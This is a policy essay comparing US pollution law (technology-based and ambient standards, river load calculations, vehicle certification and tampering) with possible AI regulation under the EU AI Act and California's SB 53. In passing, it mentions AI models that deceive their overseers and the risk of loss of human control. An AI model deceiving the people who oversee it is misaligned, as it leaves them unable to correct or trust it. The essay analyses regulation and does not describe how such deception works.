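Even the word "average" led to litigation. For incinerators and kilns that burn hazardous waste, EPA took the best 12 percent of plants and identified the control technology that the median one used, according to a court opinion on FindLaw. It then set the floor at the emissions of the worst-performing plant with the same technology, reasoning that even a good plant sometimes emits more than usual. If the median plant in the example used a certain filter, and a badly run plant with the same filter emitted 11 units, the floor would be 11 instead of 4. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this method in 2001 and a similar one for brick kilns in 2007.

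### Are uniform limits wasteful?

Ackerman and Stewart made the best-known case against such standards in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985, with another version in 1988). They argued that uniform limits waste many billions of dollars a year because they ignore differences between plants in the cost of reducing pollution and between places in the harm it does.

If two factories on the same river must each remove 10 tons of waste, and removal costs the first $100 a ton and the second $1,000 a ton, the total cost is $11,000. The river would be just as clean for $2,000 if the first factory removed all 20 tons at $100 a ton.

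Ackerman and Stewart cited twelve studies of air pollutants. In seven, traditional regulation cost more than four times as much as the cheapest way to reach the same goal, and in four it cost about 75 percent more. In the remaining study, on sulphates in Los Angeles, it cost only 7 percent more. One reason was that Los Angeles needed such deep cuts that nearly every source had to do all it could afford anyway. Ackerman and Stewart thought that reform could save more than $15 billion of the $50 billion the country spent each year to control air and water pollution. They proposed to keep the permits but let firms buy and sell them.

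Howard Latin replied in *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* (1985) that the critics were comparing real regulation with an ideal that no agency could run. He argued that officials need less information to write a uniform limit than to tailor limits to each plant and place, and that companies have fewer chances to obstruct a uniform limit. Buzbee cites both sides in *Clean Air Act Dynamism and Disappointments* (2010) and adds that few environmental laws dictate more than a level of performance, so the standards are less rigid than their critics imply.

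Wagner defended technology-based standards in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000), arguing that they are easy to write and enforce, treat competitors even-handedly and adapt well to new circumstances. She also argued on moral grounds that firms should do their best when public health is at stake. Her claim about adaptability is hard to reconcile with a fruit-canning rule from 1976, although an agency with more money and better information could have updated it. Whether the standards discourage new technology is a separate dispute.

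Experience with toxic air pollutants supports Latin's argument. Before 1990, EPA had to judge the danger to health before it set a limit, and in 20 years it regulated only a few of these pollutants. Congress then switched to technology-based limits because they seemed to have worked for toxic discharges to water.

Latin's argument is weaker against tradable permits. Officials don't need to know what each plant would have to spend to cut emissions, because the firms work that out. But they do need to measure each plant's emissions reliably, and the pollutant has to do similar damage wherever it is released. Sulphur dioxide meets those conditions much better than mercury that settles in a local lake.

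### What happened to the water

*Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2019) estimates how much cleaner the Clean Water Act made the country's rivers. Ackerman and Stewart's cost studies don't show this because they took the environmental goal as given. Keiser and Shapiro combined 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 monitoring sites with a model of the river network, and found that pollution had fallen substantially. Between 1972 and 2001 the share of waters safe for fishing grew by 12 percentage points, though more than half of river and stream miles still violate pollution standards.

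A fall after 1972 could have other causes, such as the decline of heavy industry. Keiser and Shapiro therefore studied the federal grants that the Act gave cities for sewage treatment. They compared the water upstream and downstream of each treatment plant, before and after its city received a grant. A change that affected the whole area should show up both upstream and downstream, while better treatment should show up only downstream.

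The grants made the water downstream cleaner. Keiser and Shapiro estimate that making one mile of river fishable for a year cost about $1.5 million in 2014 dollars. Cities mostly didn't use the federal money to replace their own spending. But the total rise in nearby home values was only about a quarter of what the grants cost.

House prices leave out some of the benefit. Iowa State University's *Keiser*, a news item about the research, gives the example of people who value certain fish even though they will never see or fish for them. Benefits to visitors from further away and some health effects are also hard to detect in local house prices.

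A bigger limitation for a comparison with AI law is that these cost and benefit figures are for grants to cities, not technology-based limits on factories. The effect of those limits is harder to study this way because a national limit leaves few similar factories outside it to compare against. The study therefore doesn't show that such limits worked or that they cost too much.

There is little direct evidence of what the industrial limits achieved. In *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Air Toxics Program* (2015), Fraas and Egorenkov examined the toxic air rules for five industries, including oil refining and wood furniture, and found mixed results. They explain in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (2017) that few researchers have attempted such studies, partly because they lack suitable data. The case for technology-based standards therefore depends more on how practical they are to write and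 enforce than on proof of what they achieved.

### The nearest duties in AI law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detailed guidance. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show they comply with the Act.

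Signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. It must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable. The developer then tests the model, adds safeguards where necessary, and reports to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

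The code treats the state of the art as something beyond best practice, at the forefront of research and technology. The distinction resembles the one between "best practicable" and "best available" in the Clean Water Act. But EPA converts "best available" into pounds of pollutant a day before a factory has to comply, while "state of the art" remains a phrase that the developer and the AI Office may read differently. With a phrase instead of a number, the duty rises as practice improves without anyone having to revise the rule, but a developer can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. The AI Office is roughly in the position of a permit writer with no national limit to apply.

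The code is more concrete about protecting a model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. It lists measures such as encryption and strict control of access, and a developer may substitute others that achieve the same objective. Similarly, when EPA has to prescribe equipment under the Clean Air Act, a plant may use an alternative if it can show that emissions will fall at least as much.

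California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to have a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also describe its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, how it secures model weights, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and publicly explain any major change.

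California's SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's safety framework. The framework must describe how the company incorporates recognised standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but no official decides what those are or how closely companies must follow them. A company that announced a high tolerance for risk and kept to it would probably comply. New York and Illinois impose very similar duties.

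### Could AI have a technology-based standard?

EPA can average the emissions of the best brick kilns because there are many kilns and they all do much the same thing. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If there were eight, the best five would be most of the industry, and a floor based on them would be closer to ordinary practice than to the best.

The companies also differ in how they release their models. Some keep them on their own computers, where they can filter requests and watch for misuse. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and after that they can do neither. A regulator could put open-weight developers in their own subcategory, as EPA did with apple juice, but their limit might then be very loose because they have fewer controls to choose from. Holding them to the same standard as closed developers might amount to banning open weights. EPA rarely faces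 such a stark choice, because two factories that make different products can usually both treat their wastewater.

Whether a proven control exists depends on the risk. Banks and defence contractors have protected valuable data for decades, so a regulator could borrow their methods even if every AI company had poor security. The Clean Water Act takes this approach when all the plants in an industry perform badly. To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block them. These measures help but aren't reliable. No remedy for models that deceive the people overseeing them is close to being "adequately demonstrated".

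A regulator could set a standard for filters by averaging, as EPA does. Suppose five developers' filters face the same 1,000 attempts to obtain help with a weapon and let through 1, 2, 2, 4 and 11. The average is 4, so the regulator could require filters to let through no more than 4. That limit would be a weaker guide to harm than a limit on a pollutant. People who want to misuse a model will keep trying new methods, so a good score may be out of date within months. The damage from many pollutants also grows with the quantity released, while a single successful request could matter more than hundreds of trivial ones.

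Legislators could reasonably write a technology-based standard for the security of model weights now, and perhaps one for filters if an independent body kept updating the test. It's too early to write one for deception and loss of control, because officials would have no proven method to copy and no result to measure.

### Plans that companies write themselves

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), doubt that fixed standards suit AI at all. They argue that regulators can write general rules for a fairly stable group of products with well-understood problems, but that AI systems differ too much and change too fast. They give the example of a ban on using race as an input. A model could still learn to discriminate from postal codes, and the ban might stop developers from detecting the discrimination.

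They prefer management-based regulation, in which people at each firm monitor the AI throughout training and use. They compare this to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom of movement as long as somebody holds the other end. They make an exception for narrow uses. An AI braking system in a car, for example, could reasonably be required to pass the same test as any other brakes.

This argument is convincing for general-purpose models, where a regulator can't foresee most of the uses. It is weaker for the theft of weights, because encryption protects them in much the same way whatever the model is for.

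Pollution law also relies on management practices where numeric limits don't work well. According to EPA, the national rules for fish farms and large livestock operations contain no numeric limits and consist of practices that the permit must include. EPA chooses those practices, and they bind every farm the rules cover, whereas under the state frontier AI laws each developer chooses its own.

A company knows more about its models than any official does, which is a good reason to let it write its own plan. The main weakness of management-based regulation is that the company also pays for every safeguard and loses time to competitors while it tests, so it has a reason to write an undemanding plan. An auditor who compares the company's conduct with its plan will notice where it departs from the plan, but may have no grounds to object that the plan itself is weak.

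A legislature could let a regulator reject inadequate plans, though the regulator would need expert staff and a way to judge what is adequate. To develop one, officials could read all the published frameworks, identify the safeguards that the most careful companies use, and require the others to adopt them, much as EPA surveys an industry before it sets a limit.

This could backfire if officials relied on what companies promise, because a company that expected its promises to become everyone's legal minimum would have a reason to promise less. EPA avoids this problem by calculating its floor from what plants actually emit. The equivalent for AI would be to survey what developers do, and Illinois's audits could start to supply that information in 2028.

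## Limits based on the condition of air, water and society

Every factory on a river can meet its technology-based limit while the river stays too dirty for fish, because that limit doesn't depend on how many other factories there are. An ambient standard sets the condition the river must meet and derives each polluter's limit from it. Congress tried this first for water, where it failed, and then for air, where it worked considerably better. The idea is tempting for AI too, since most people care more about how much fraud or discrimination there is than about a model's properties.

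### From a river's condition to one factory's permit

A state first chooses a use for each stretch of water, such as swimming or fishing, and sets the pollutant levels that the use can tolerate. It then samples the water. For each pollutant that exceeds its level, the state must calculate a "total maximum daily load", the most that can enter the river each day without breaking the standard. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the formula:

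total load = shares for pipes + shares for diffuse and natural sources + margin of safety

Suppose a river flows at 10 cubic metres, or 10,000 litres, a second, and the standard allows 1 milligram of a pollutant per litre. The river can carry

10,000 litres × 1 milligram = 10 grams a second

10 grams × 86,400 seconds = 864 kilograms a day

A 10 percent margin of safety takes up 86 kilograms. If 300 kilograms wash off farmland, about 478 kilograms are left for the factories and sewage works that discharge through pipes.

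If those plants now discharge 600 kilograms between them, they have to cut about a fifth. The state must still decide how to divide the cut. It could require the same percentage from every plant, require more from plants that can cut cheaply, or require less from the town's main employer. A plant has no limit it can violate until officials write its share into its permit.

Small errors in the inputs change the result a lot. If the farms contribute 400 kilograms, discharge from the pipes must fall 37 percent, to 378 kilograms. In a dry month with half the flow, the river can carry only 432 kilograms, which would leave 89 for the pipes if runoff stayed at the original estimate. Less would probably wash off the fields in dry weather, which is one reason EPA wants states to account for the seasons. The calculation also assumes that pollution mixes evenly through the river, and states use more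 complicated models where that assumption is too crude.

A state measures air pollution with monitors and estimates its sources with a model of wind, weather and stack heights. Suppose a monitor shows 100 parts per billion of sulphur dioxide against the standard of 75, and the state estimates that 60 come from one power plant and 40 from everything else. If the other sources stay the same, the plant's contribution has to fall from 60 to 35. The concentration the plant causes is roughly proportional to its emissions, so it must cut them by about 42 percent.

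Ozone is harder to control because little of it is emitted directly. It forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and vapours from cars, factories and trees, and cutting only one of these ingredients sometimes does little to reduce it. This is partly why ozone has fallen much less than sulphur dioxide since 1970.

### The water law that failed

The Water Quality Act of 1965 required standards for rivers and lakes that cross state lines. If the water fell below the standard, the federal government could sue whoever was polluting it. In *Environmental Protection Agency v. California ex rel. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), Supreme Court Justice Byron White blamed the law's failure partly on the standards, which focused on the tolerable effects of pollution instead of its preventable causes. He also blamed an awkward split of responsibility between federal and state officials,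 and slow enforcement.

The procedure was slow. Before suing, federal officials had to hold a conference with the state agencies, give the state six months to act, and call a public hearing. Justice Amy Coney Barrett describes these steps in her partial dissent in the Supreme Court's *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) and cites a Senate committee's finding that the government had begun only one enforcement action before 1970.

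Faster procedures would not have solved the problem of proof. Suppose ten factories each put 100 kilograms a day into the river described above, and farms add 300. The total is 1,300 kilograms a day, or about 1.5 milligrams per litre, well over the standard. If any one factory closed, the river would still carry 1,200 kilograms a day and exceed the standard, so each owner could truthfully tell a court that closing their factory would not end the violation.

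Some states avoided this by issuing permits with limits for each polluter, but others didn't. Federal officials also revived an 1899 law that banned discharges without a federal permit. The law helped, but officials applied it only to industry, and two federal agencies shared the job of running it.

In 1972 Congress required a permit for every pipe and put technology-based limits first. An inspector could compare a factory's discharge with the limit in its permit, without having to "work backward from an overpolluted body of water", as White put it. Ambient standards stayed in the law as a backup for waters where the technology-based limits weren't enough.

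Congress changed the permits, the penalties and the division of power at the same time, so the episode is weaker evidence against ambient standards than it seems. The 1965 standards might have worked if the federal government had had permits and stiff fines to enforce them. The backup limits based on water quality also went largely unused for two decades. According to GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2013), states calculated few daily loads until citizen groups began suing EPA in the mid-1990s.

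### San Francisco's sewage

San Francisco's Oceanside sewage treatment plant serves about 250,000 people, and household sewage and rainwater reach it through the same sewers. Heavy rain can overwhelm the system and send raw sewage into the Pacific. In 2019 EPA added two conditions to the plant's permit. They barred the city from contributing to a violation of any water quality standard and from creating pollution or a nuisance as California law defines them. Neither condition set a numerical limit or specified what the city had to build.

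The Supreme Court ruled five to four in March 2025 that the Clean Water Act doesn't authorise such "end-result" conditions. Justice Samuel Alito, for the majority, reasoned that Congress had told EPA to work out what a discharger must do to protect the water, and that EPA can't pass this job to the discharger. He compared EPA to teachers who are asked to implement a state mathematics standard and merely tell their pupils to make sure they pass the test.

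Alito also relied on the Act's "permit shield", under which a discharger that obeys its permit is treated as obeying the Act. The shield would give little protection if a city could follow every specific instruction and still be liable because the ocean fell below standard. That liability can be large, and a separate suit over San Francisco's other plant sought $10 billion in penalties. The Act also contains no method for dividing blame among dozens of dischargers that share a river, which Alito took as a sign that Congress never meant to revive the pre-1972 approach.

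Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the conditions were plainly "limitations" in the ordinary sense. A doctor can limit a patient's diet by requiring the loss of 20 pounds in six months without prescribing a menu. A court could strike down an individual condition if it was unreasonable, for instance because the polluter shared the river with many others. San Francisco could not raise that objection, since it was the only significant discharger at the spot in question.

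She also argued that EPA sometimes lacks the information to be more specific. The city, for example, hadn't updated its plan for overflows since 1991. Without a general condition, EPA would have to delay or refuse permits. Alito replied that EPA could demand the information and withhold the permit until it arrived, but EPA seems unlikely to close a large city's sewers over missing paperwork.

Alito's argument is most persuasive when ten factories discharge into the same river. Barrett's is most persuasive when a single discharger knows far more about its own system than the regulator does, but the majority adopted one rule for both situations.

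The appeals court then struck the two conditions from the permit and sent it back to EPA, according to its order in FindLaw's *City and County of San Francisco v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. EPA has since proposed to drop a similar condition from its general permit for building sites, according to *EPA Proposes 2027 Construction General Permit for Public Comment* by Beveridge & Diamond, the law firm that represented San Francisco. The old permit required builders to control discharges "as necessary to meet applicable water quality standards". The new one would describe the discharge itself, for example whether it contains floating or suspended solids. JD Supra's *Oregon Court of Appeals Confirms Removal of Receiving Water Limits* reports that a state court has allowed Oregon to remove such conditions too, despite a rule against weakening permits.

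*Shifting the Burden of Dirty Waters*, in The Regulatory Review, objects that the ruling moves the burden from polluters, who used to have to show that their discharges were safe, to public agencies. That is a fair description of who now does the work, but EPA can still base a factory's limit on the condition of the river, as long as it calculates the limit and states it in writing.

### Why air was easier

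The Clean Air Act of 1970 also relies on ambient standards, and it has lasted partly because it has few of them. EPA sets national standards for six common pollutants: sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide, ozone, lead and particles. By contrast, each state sets its own standards for each body of water, and states had produced nearly 50,000 daily-load calculations by 2013.

EPA must set the main air standards at a level that protects health, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost when it does so. A state therefore can't attract industry by choosing a weaker standard. Each state chooses how to meet the standards in a plan that EPA must approve, with enforceable limits for particular plants.

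The Act also pressures states that fall behind. EPA designates each area as in "attainment" or "nonattainment" for each pollutant. In a nonattainment area, a large new plant must match the lowest emission rate that similar plants achieve, and its owner must offset its emissions with cuts elsewhere. If a state fails to produce an adequate plan, EPA can require larger cuts elsewhere for each new plant, block federal highway money, and finally write the plan itself.

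Despite these measures, states still missed their deadlines. Congress originally set deadlines in the 1970s for healthy air everywhere, then postponed them, and many cities still violate the ozone standard.

### Counties in and out of compliance

The Act's other rules, such as those on new cars, apply throughout the country, so the national fall in pollution doesn't show what the ambient standards achieved. Economists have instead compared nonattainment counties, which face stricter local rules, with attainment counties.

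Henderson (1996), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation*, studied ozone regulation. When a county switched from attainment of the air quality standard to nonattainment, its regulators made more effort, its air improved and polluting industries left. The working-paper version puts the improvement in ozone readings at 3 to 8 percent, depending on the measure. Some of the plants moved to cleaner places. According to the paper's abstract, the number of heavily polluting establishments grew by 7 to 9 percent in counties that reached three years of attainment. Henderson also found that a county could improve the peak readings that determine its status without improving its typical air.

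In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Greenstone measured the economic cost by following individual plants over time. He allowed for shocks that hit a whole industry or a whole county, because many dirty industrial counties were in decline anyway and a simple comparison would have been misleading. Relative to attainment counties, nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion in capital and $75 billion of output in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987.

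The figure of 590,000 lost jobs is relative to attainment counties, so it double-counts jobs that moved there. If a firm moves 100 jobs from a nonattainment county to an attainment county, the gap between the two grows by 200, although the country has lost none. Henderson's evidence suggests that many jobs moved this way, so the national loss was probably well below 590,000. Greenstone describes the decline as modest compared with the whole manufacturing sector.

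In *Does Air Quality Matter?*, Chay and Greenstone (2005) used house prices to estimate the benefits of cleaner air. Dirty cities often have high wages, which push prices up and hide the effect of bad air. They therefore used the nonattainment designations of the mid-1970s, which reduced particles in some counties for reasons that had little to do with the local economy. A 10 percent fall in particles raised house values by about 2 to 3.5 percent. The improvement from the designations was associated with a $45 billion gain in home values in those counties over the 1970s.

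The designations affected the survival and size of plants as well as how much industry a county had. Becker and Henderson (1997), in a working paper on firms in polluting industries, found that older plants were much more likely to survive because the rules exempted them from the strictest requirements. New plants in nonattainment areas started out 50 to 100 percent larger than those in attainment areas, apparently because owners preferred to negotiate one big permit at the start. Among plants more than ten years old, the difference in size had disappeared.

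These studies are fairly good evidence that ambient standards cleaned the air where they were binding, at least for ozone and particles. The evidence for sulphur dioxide is much weaker, and nonattainment status seems to explain little of its steep fall. Before 1978, officials assigned the status to whole regions, so a clean county could be in nonattainment because of a dirty neighbour. Studies that classify counties by their own pollution will have misclassified some of them for those years. Attainment counties also had rules, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure the Act's total effect.

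### Goals for governments or rules for polluters

David Schoenbrod worked to carry out the Clean Air Act as a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, and later decided that the 1970 Act had been a mistake. In *Goal Statutes or Rules Statutes*, Schoenbrod (1982) argued that the Act mainly regulates government, since it orders EPA and the states to take certain steps by certain dates. Congress itself set requirements for new cars, but didn't decide what any other polluter had to do.

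Schoenbrod thought this was why the Act was so popular. The House passed it by 375 to 1 and the Senate without opposition. Legislators could take credit for promising healthy air and leave others the unpopular job of deciding which factories would pay for it. The promise was also less clear than it sounded, because there is no level of pollution below which nobody is harmed, so a duty to protect health completely gave EPA no basis for choosing a standard. EPA had to balance health against cost while denying that it was doing so.

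The procedure also needs more information about the effects of pollution than scientists can supply. A state or company that wants a weaker limit can dispute every estimate. Schoenbrod proposed that Congress write emission limits for the major industries into the statute. He accepted that these limits would be cruder, too strict where the air was already clean and too lenient where factories were crowded together, but thought they would at least take effect.

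The later county studies suggest that he was too pessimistic about what goals could achieve, though he was right about the delays. To control acid rain, Congress eventually adopted something like his proposal in 1990, when it listed 110 power plants in the statute and allotted each a quantity of sulphur dioxide. That worked for one pollutant with a small number of large sources that Congress could name. Numbers in statutes also go out of date, as California's compute threshold has begun to do.

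### Farms

Rain washes fertiliser, manure and soil off fields and into rivers along their whole length, so regulators have no pipe to sample. The amount depends on the weather, the slope and what the farmer did months before, and thousands of farms may each contribute a little. Congress left this runoff out of the permit system. When it added a programme for diffuse pollution in 1987, it relied largely on grants and voluntary measures.

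The daily-load calculation still gives farms a share, but no permit enforces it. GAO surveyed the state officials responsible for a random sample of 191 older load plans, and 93 percent replied. They reported that 83 percent of the plans had met their targets for pipes, but only 20 percent had met their targets for diffuse sources. The officials were judging their own programmes, so these figures may be too high. GAO also asked independent experts to review 25 of the plans. In 12 of them, the experts found little or nothing about what actions were needed or who should take them.

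When farms fail to make their share of the pollution cuts, regulators can only require larger cuts from sources that discharge through pipes, which may not be enough. If the farms on the river in the example released 900 kilograms a day, the water would fail its standard even with every factory closed. GAO cites an EPA estimate that, at past rates of funding and restoration, cleaning up all the waters that diffuse pollution has damaged would take more than 1,000 years.

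Governments can still regulate diffuse sources. A state could require every farm to leave a strip of unploughed land beside streams. Because this rule governs what farmers do, an inspector could check compliance from the road, and nobody would have to trace fertiliser back to a particular field.

### What an ambient standard for AI would need

An ambient standard for AI would set a target for some condition of society and leave officials to work out what companies must do to meet it. This would require measuring the condition, agreeing on a tolerable level, and tracing the harm to its sources well enough to assign each a share of the responsibility.

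Existing counts of AI incidents are a poor substitute for an air monitor, which samples the air every hour regardless of press coverage. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from more harm and how much from more attention. A wrongful arrest and an embarrassing chatbot reply each count as one incident.

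**Bias in hiring** comes closest to meeting the requirements. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost responses. The study measures a condition in the labour market and traces it to particular companies. A government could repeat it every year and compare companies that use a particular AI screening tool with similar companies that don't.

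Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 set a rough tolerable level by treating it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold. But this test applies to one employer at a time, so it works more like an emission limit. An official who can already measure each employer's ratio has little need to start from the state of the whole labour market.

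The exception is when many employers buy the same tool. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, an applicant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same tool and it gives them the same answer about each applicant, the chance is 1 in 2. Each employer's own figures would look the same in both cases, just as no single factory puts the river over its limit, so somebody would have to measure the whole market to notice the difference.

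**Fraud** can be partly measured. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, a third more than the year before. That total covers all kinds of online crime, and people who send money after hearing a cloned voice may never learn that it was artificial. Investigators who find out may be unable to identify the model, particularly if the criminals downloaded it and ran it on their own computers. Fraud also existed before AI and would continue without it.

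AI-enabled fraud looks more like farm runoff than like a smokestack. A legislature could set a national target for it, but the target would probably bind an agency and no company, which was Schoenbrod's complaint about clean air. Alternatively, it could forbid developers to contribute to a rise in fraud. The San Francisco ruling wouldn't prevent this, because it interprets only the Clean Water Act, but the problem behind the ruling would return, and a careful developer could face penalties because criminals had switched to a competitor's model.

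Britain assigns responsibility for one kind of fraud without tracing its cause. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims whom criminals trick into transferring money, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. This gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments whatever technology the criminal used. The rule works because every transfer involves two easily identified banks, but no equally simple rule would identify the developer of an AI model used in the fraud.

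**Cyberattacks** can be easier to trace. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic could detect this because the attackers were using a model on its servers.

Cyberattacks are harder to measure than fraud, since many victims keep quiet and others don't know they have been attacked. Defenders also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, so a model may cause some attacks and prevent others, and it could prevent more than it causes. There is also no obvious tolerable level of attacks. Most of the damage could come from one or two very large ones, so several quiet years would be little help in judging the danger. This is much less of a problem for sulphur dioxide, because a three-year average is a good guide to what people are breathing.

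### Limits on risk

Full proposals for an ambient standard of this kind are hard to find. The nearest is probably in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, which uses an estimated risk in place of a measured condition. A threshold might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points. Developers would then work out which capabilities would make a model exceed the threshold.

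Regulators could divide up AI risk much as they divide up the pollution allowed in the river. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a major attack that AI makes possible. It reserves a tenth of that as a margin of safety and divides the rest equally among nine developers. Each may then add an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000. If a tenth developer enters the market, equal shares would be smaller, and the government would have to decide whether established companies should give up part of theirs.

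Most of the numbers for the river come from a flow gauge and a laboratory test. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how much a particular model, with particular safeguards, adds to the chance of an attack that has never happened. Two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are unreliable. For now, they advise companies to base decisions mainly on measured capabilities and to use the risk thresholds to help choose which capabilities matter. They also think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies.

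## Vehicles: certifying the product and controlling its use

A state can divide the emissions cuts it needs among power plants, but not among millions of drivers. Measuring what every car emits on the road would be inaccurate and far too expensive. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues believe that no government has ever taxed these emissions directly (*Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, 2023). Congress instead made carmakers responsible for how much their cars pollute per mile. Separate rules, mostly run by states and cities, apply to drivers.

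### From the driving test to the recall

The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* bars manufacturers from selling a new car without a "certificate of conformity" from EPA. Each certificate covers a "test group" of models with similar engines and emissions. It is valid for only one model year, according to EPA's *How to Obtain a Copy of a Certificate of Conformity*.

The manufacturer tests the version in the group that it expects to pollute most. The car runs on rollers for about 30 minutes, and the official procedure prescribes the fuel and the speed at every second. Pollution controls wear out, so the manufacturer multiplies the result by a "deterioration factor", which predicts how much emissions will rise over the car's "useful life". That life has ranged from 50,000 to 150,000 miles, depending on the standard. Suppose a car emits 2 grams of carbon monoxide a mile when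 new and the factor is 1.5:

2 × 1.5 = 3 grams a mile

The car would have met the 3.4-gram limit that applied through most of the 1980s and 1990s. With a factor of 1.8, the result would have been 3.6 grams and the car would have failed.

EPA repeats some of these tests itself. In the late 2000s it checked about 15 percent of test groups, according to *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, a guide from the website TransportPolicy. It picked two thirds of them at random and the rest for reasons such as new technology or a result close to the limit. A car that fails twice gets no certificate.

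In the 1970s EPA found that some manufacturers were building cars that polluted more than the prototypes they had submitted. It began ordering tests of cars straight off the assembly line. Manufacturers soon tested about 100 times as many cars as EPA audited, and failures became so rare that EPA moved staff to checking cars already on the road.

A 1999 rule in the Federal Register requires manufacturers to test customers' cars when they are about one and four years old. EPA also borrows cars from owners near its laboratory in Michigan, and has paid them about $20 a day plus the use of another car. In 2007 it tested 142 vehicles from 47 groups. Nine vehicles failed, and only one group did badly enough to need further investigation.

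If a substantial number of properly maintained cars exceed the limit, EPA can order the manufacturer to recall and repair them at its own expense. Most manufacturers act before EPA orders them to. Jacobsen and colleagues report that recalls covered 80 million vehicles between 1975 and 2008, about 16 percent of those sold, though some recalls involved only minor reclassifications. To avoid recalls, manufacturers aim well below the limit, and new vehicles have typically emitted about half of what the standards allow.

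EPA can therefore weaken a standard considerably without changing its numerical limit. In July 2026 it proposed changes to a rule on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks but left the numerical limits in place, as Guillén and Anchondo (2026) report in *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule*. According to Law360's *EPA Floats Compliance Changes To Truck Emission Regs*, the proposal would reduce the mileage over which trucks built in 2027 must meet those limits. EPA would also remove software that cuts a truck's power when it runs out of the fluid that cleans its exhaust. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), eight environmental groups estimate that if just 2 percent of heavy trucks ran without the fluid, heavy trucks' total nitrogen oxide emissions through 2055 could rise by as much as 38 percent. The groups oppose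 the proposal, and the 2 percent is an assumption, but even a small share of trucks could have a large effect because a truck without the fluid can emit up to 100 times as much nitrogen oxide as one with it.

### Tampering

Certifying a car does little good if its owner later removes the pollution controls. In 1970 Congress banned manufacturers and dealers from knowingly disabling a car's pollution controls after its sale. It extended the ban to repair shops and fleet operators in 1977 and to everyone in 1990, when it also banned parts whose main effect is to defeat the controls. Owners may still make ordinary repairs with parts from companies other than the car's manufacturer, or convert a car to a cleaner fuel if it still meets the standard.

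EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners removed the controls entirely from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, roughly 15 percent of those originally certified with controls. The extra pollution was equivalent to adding more than 9 million legal trucks to the roads, or about 16 for each altered one. The estimate uses evidence from EPA's investigations, including companies' sales records. It covers only sellers that the agency had investigated, so the true number is probably higher.

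EPA concentrates on companies that make and sell the illegal parts and software, because there are far fewer of them than there are truck owners. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with onboard diagnostic devices. DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026) reports that civil cases can continue. These were already much more common, with 172 from 2020 to 2023 compared with 17 criminal cases, but a seller may treat a fine as a business cost, which it can't do with a prison sentence.

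### What the exhaust standards achieved

The evidence for vehicle standards is much stronger than the evidence for technology-based limits on factories. Jacobsen and colleagues collected test results for nearly every new car and light truck model sold in the United States from 1972 to 2020, along with a sample of earlier vehicles. Emissions per mile of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides each fell by more than 99 percent from before regulation. Carbon monoxide fell from 83 grams a mile in the 1960s to half a gram in 2020.

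Better engineering might have produced some of this without any law. Comparing vehicles that faced different standards at the same time helps separate the effect of the law from that of engineering. California, which can set its own stricter limits, regulated carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from the 1966 model year, two years before the federal government. Emissions from California cars fell in 1966, while those from cars sold elsewhere didn't fall until 1968. Manufacturers evidently had the technology but didn't use it in other states until the law required it. In 1984 the carbon monoxide standard tightened sharply for light trucks but not for cars, and only the trucks improved.

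Overall, they attribute between half and all of the decline to the standards. They also estimate that the benefits of the standards introduced in 2004 were 10 to 15 times the costs. They caution that their results may not apply if the standards had tightened much faster, since manufacturers would not have had time to develop the technology.

### Miles, old cars and traffic

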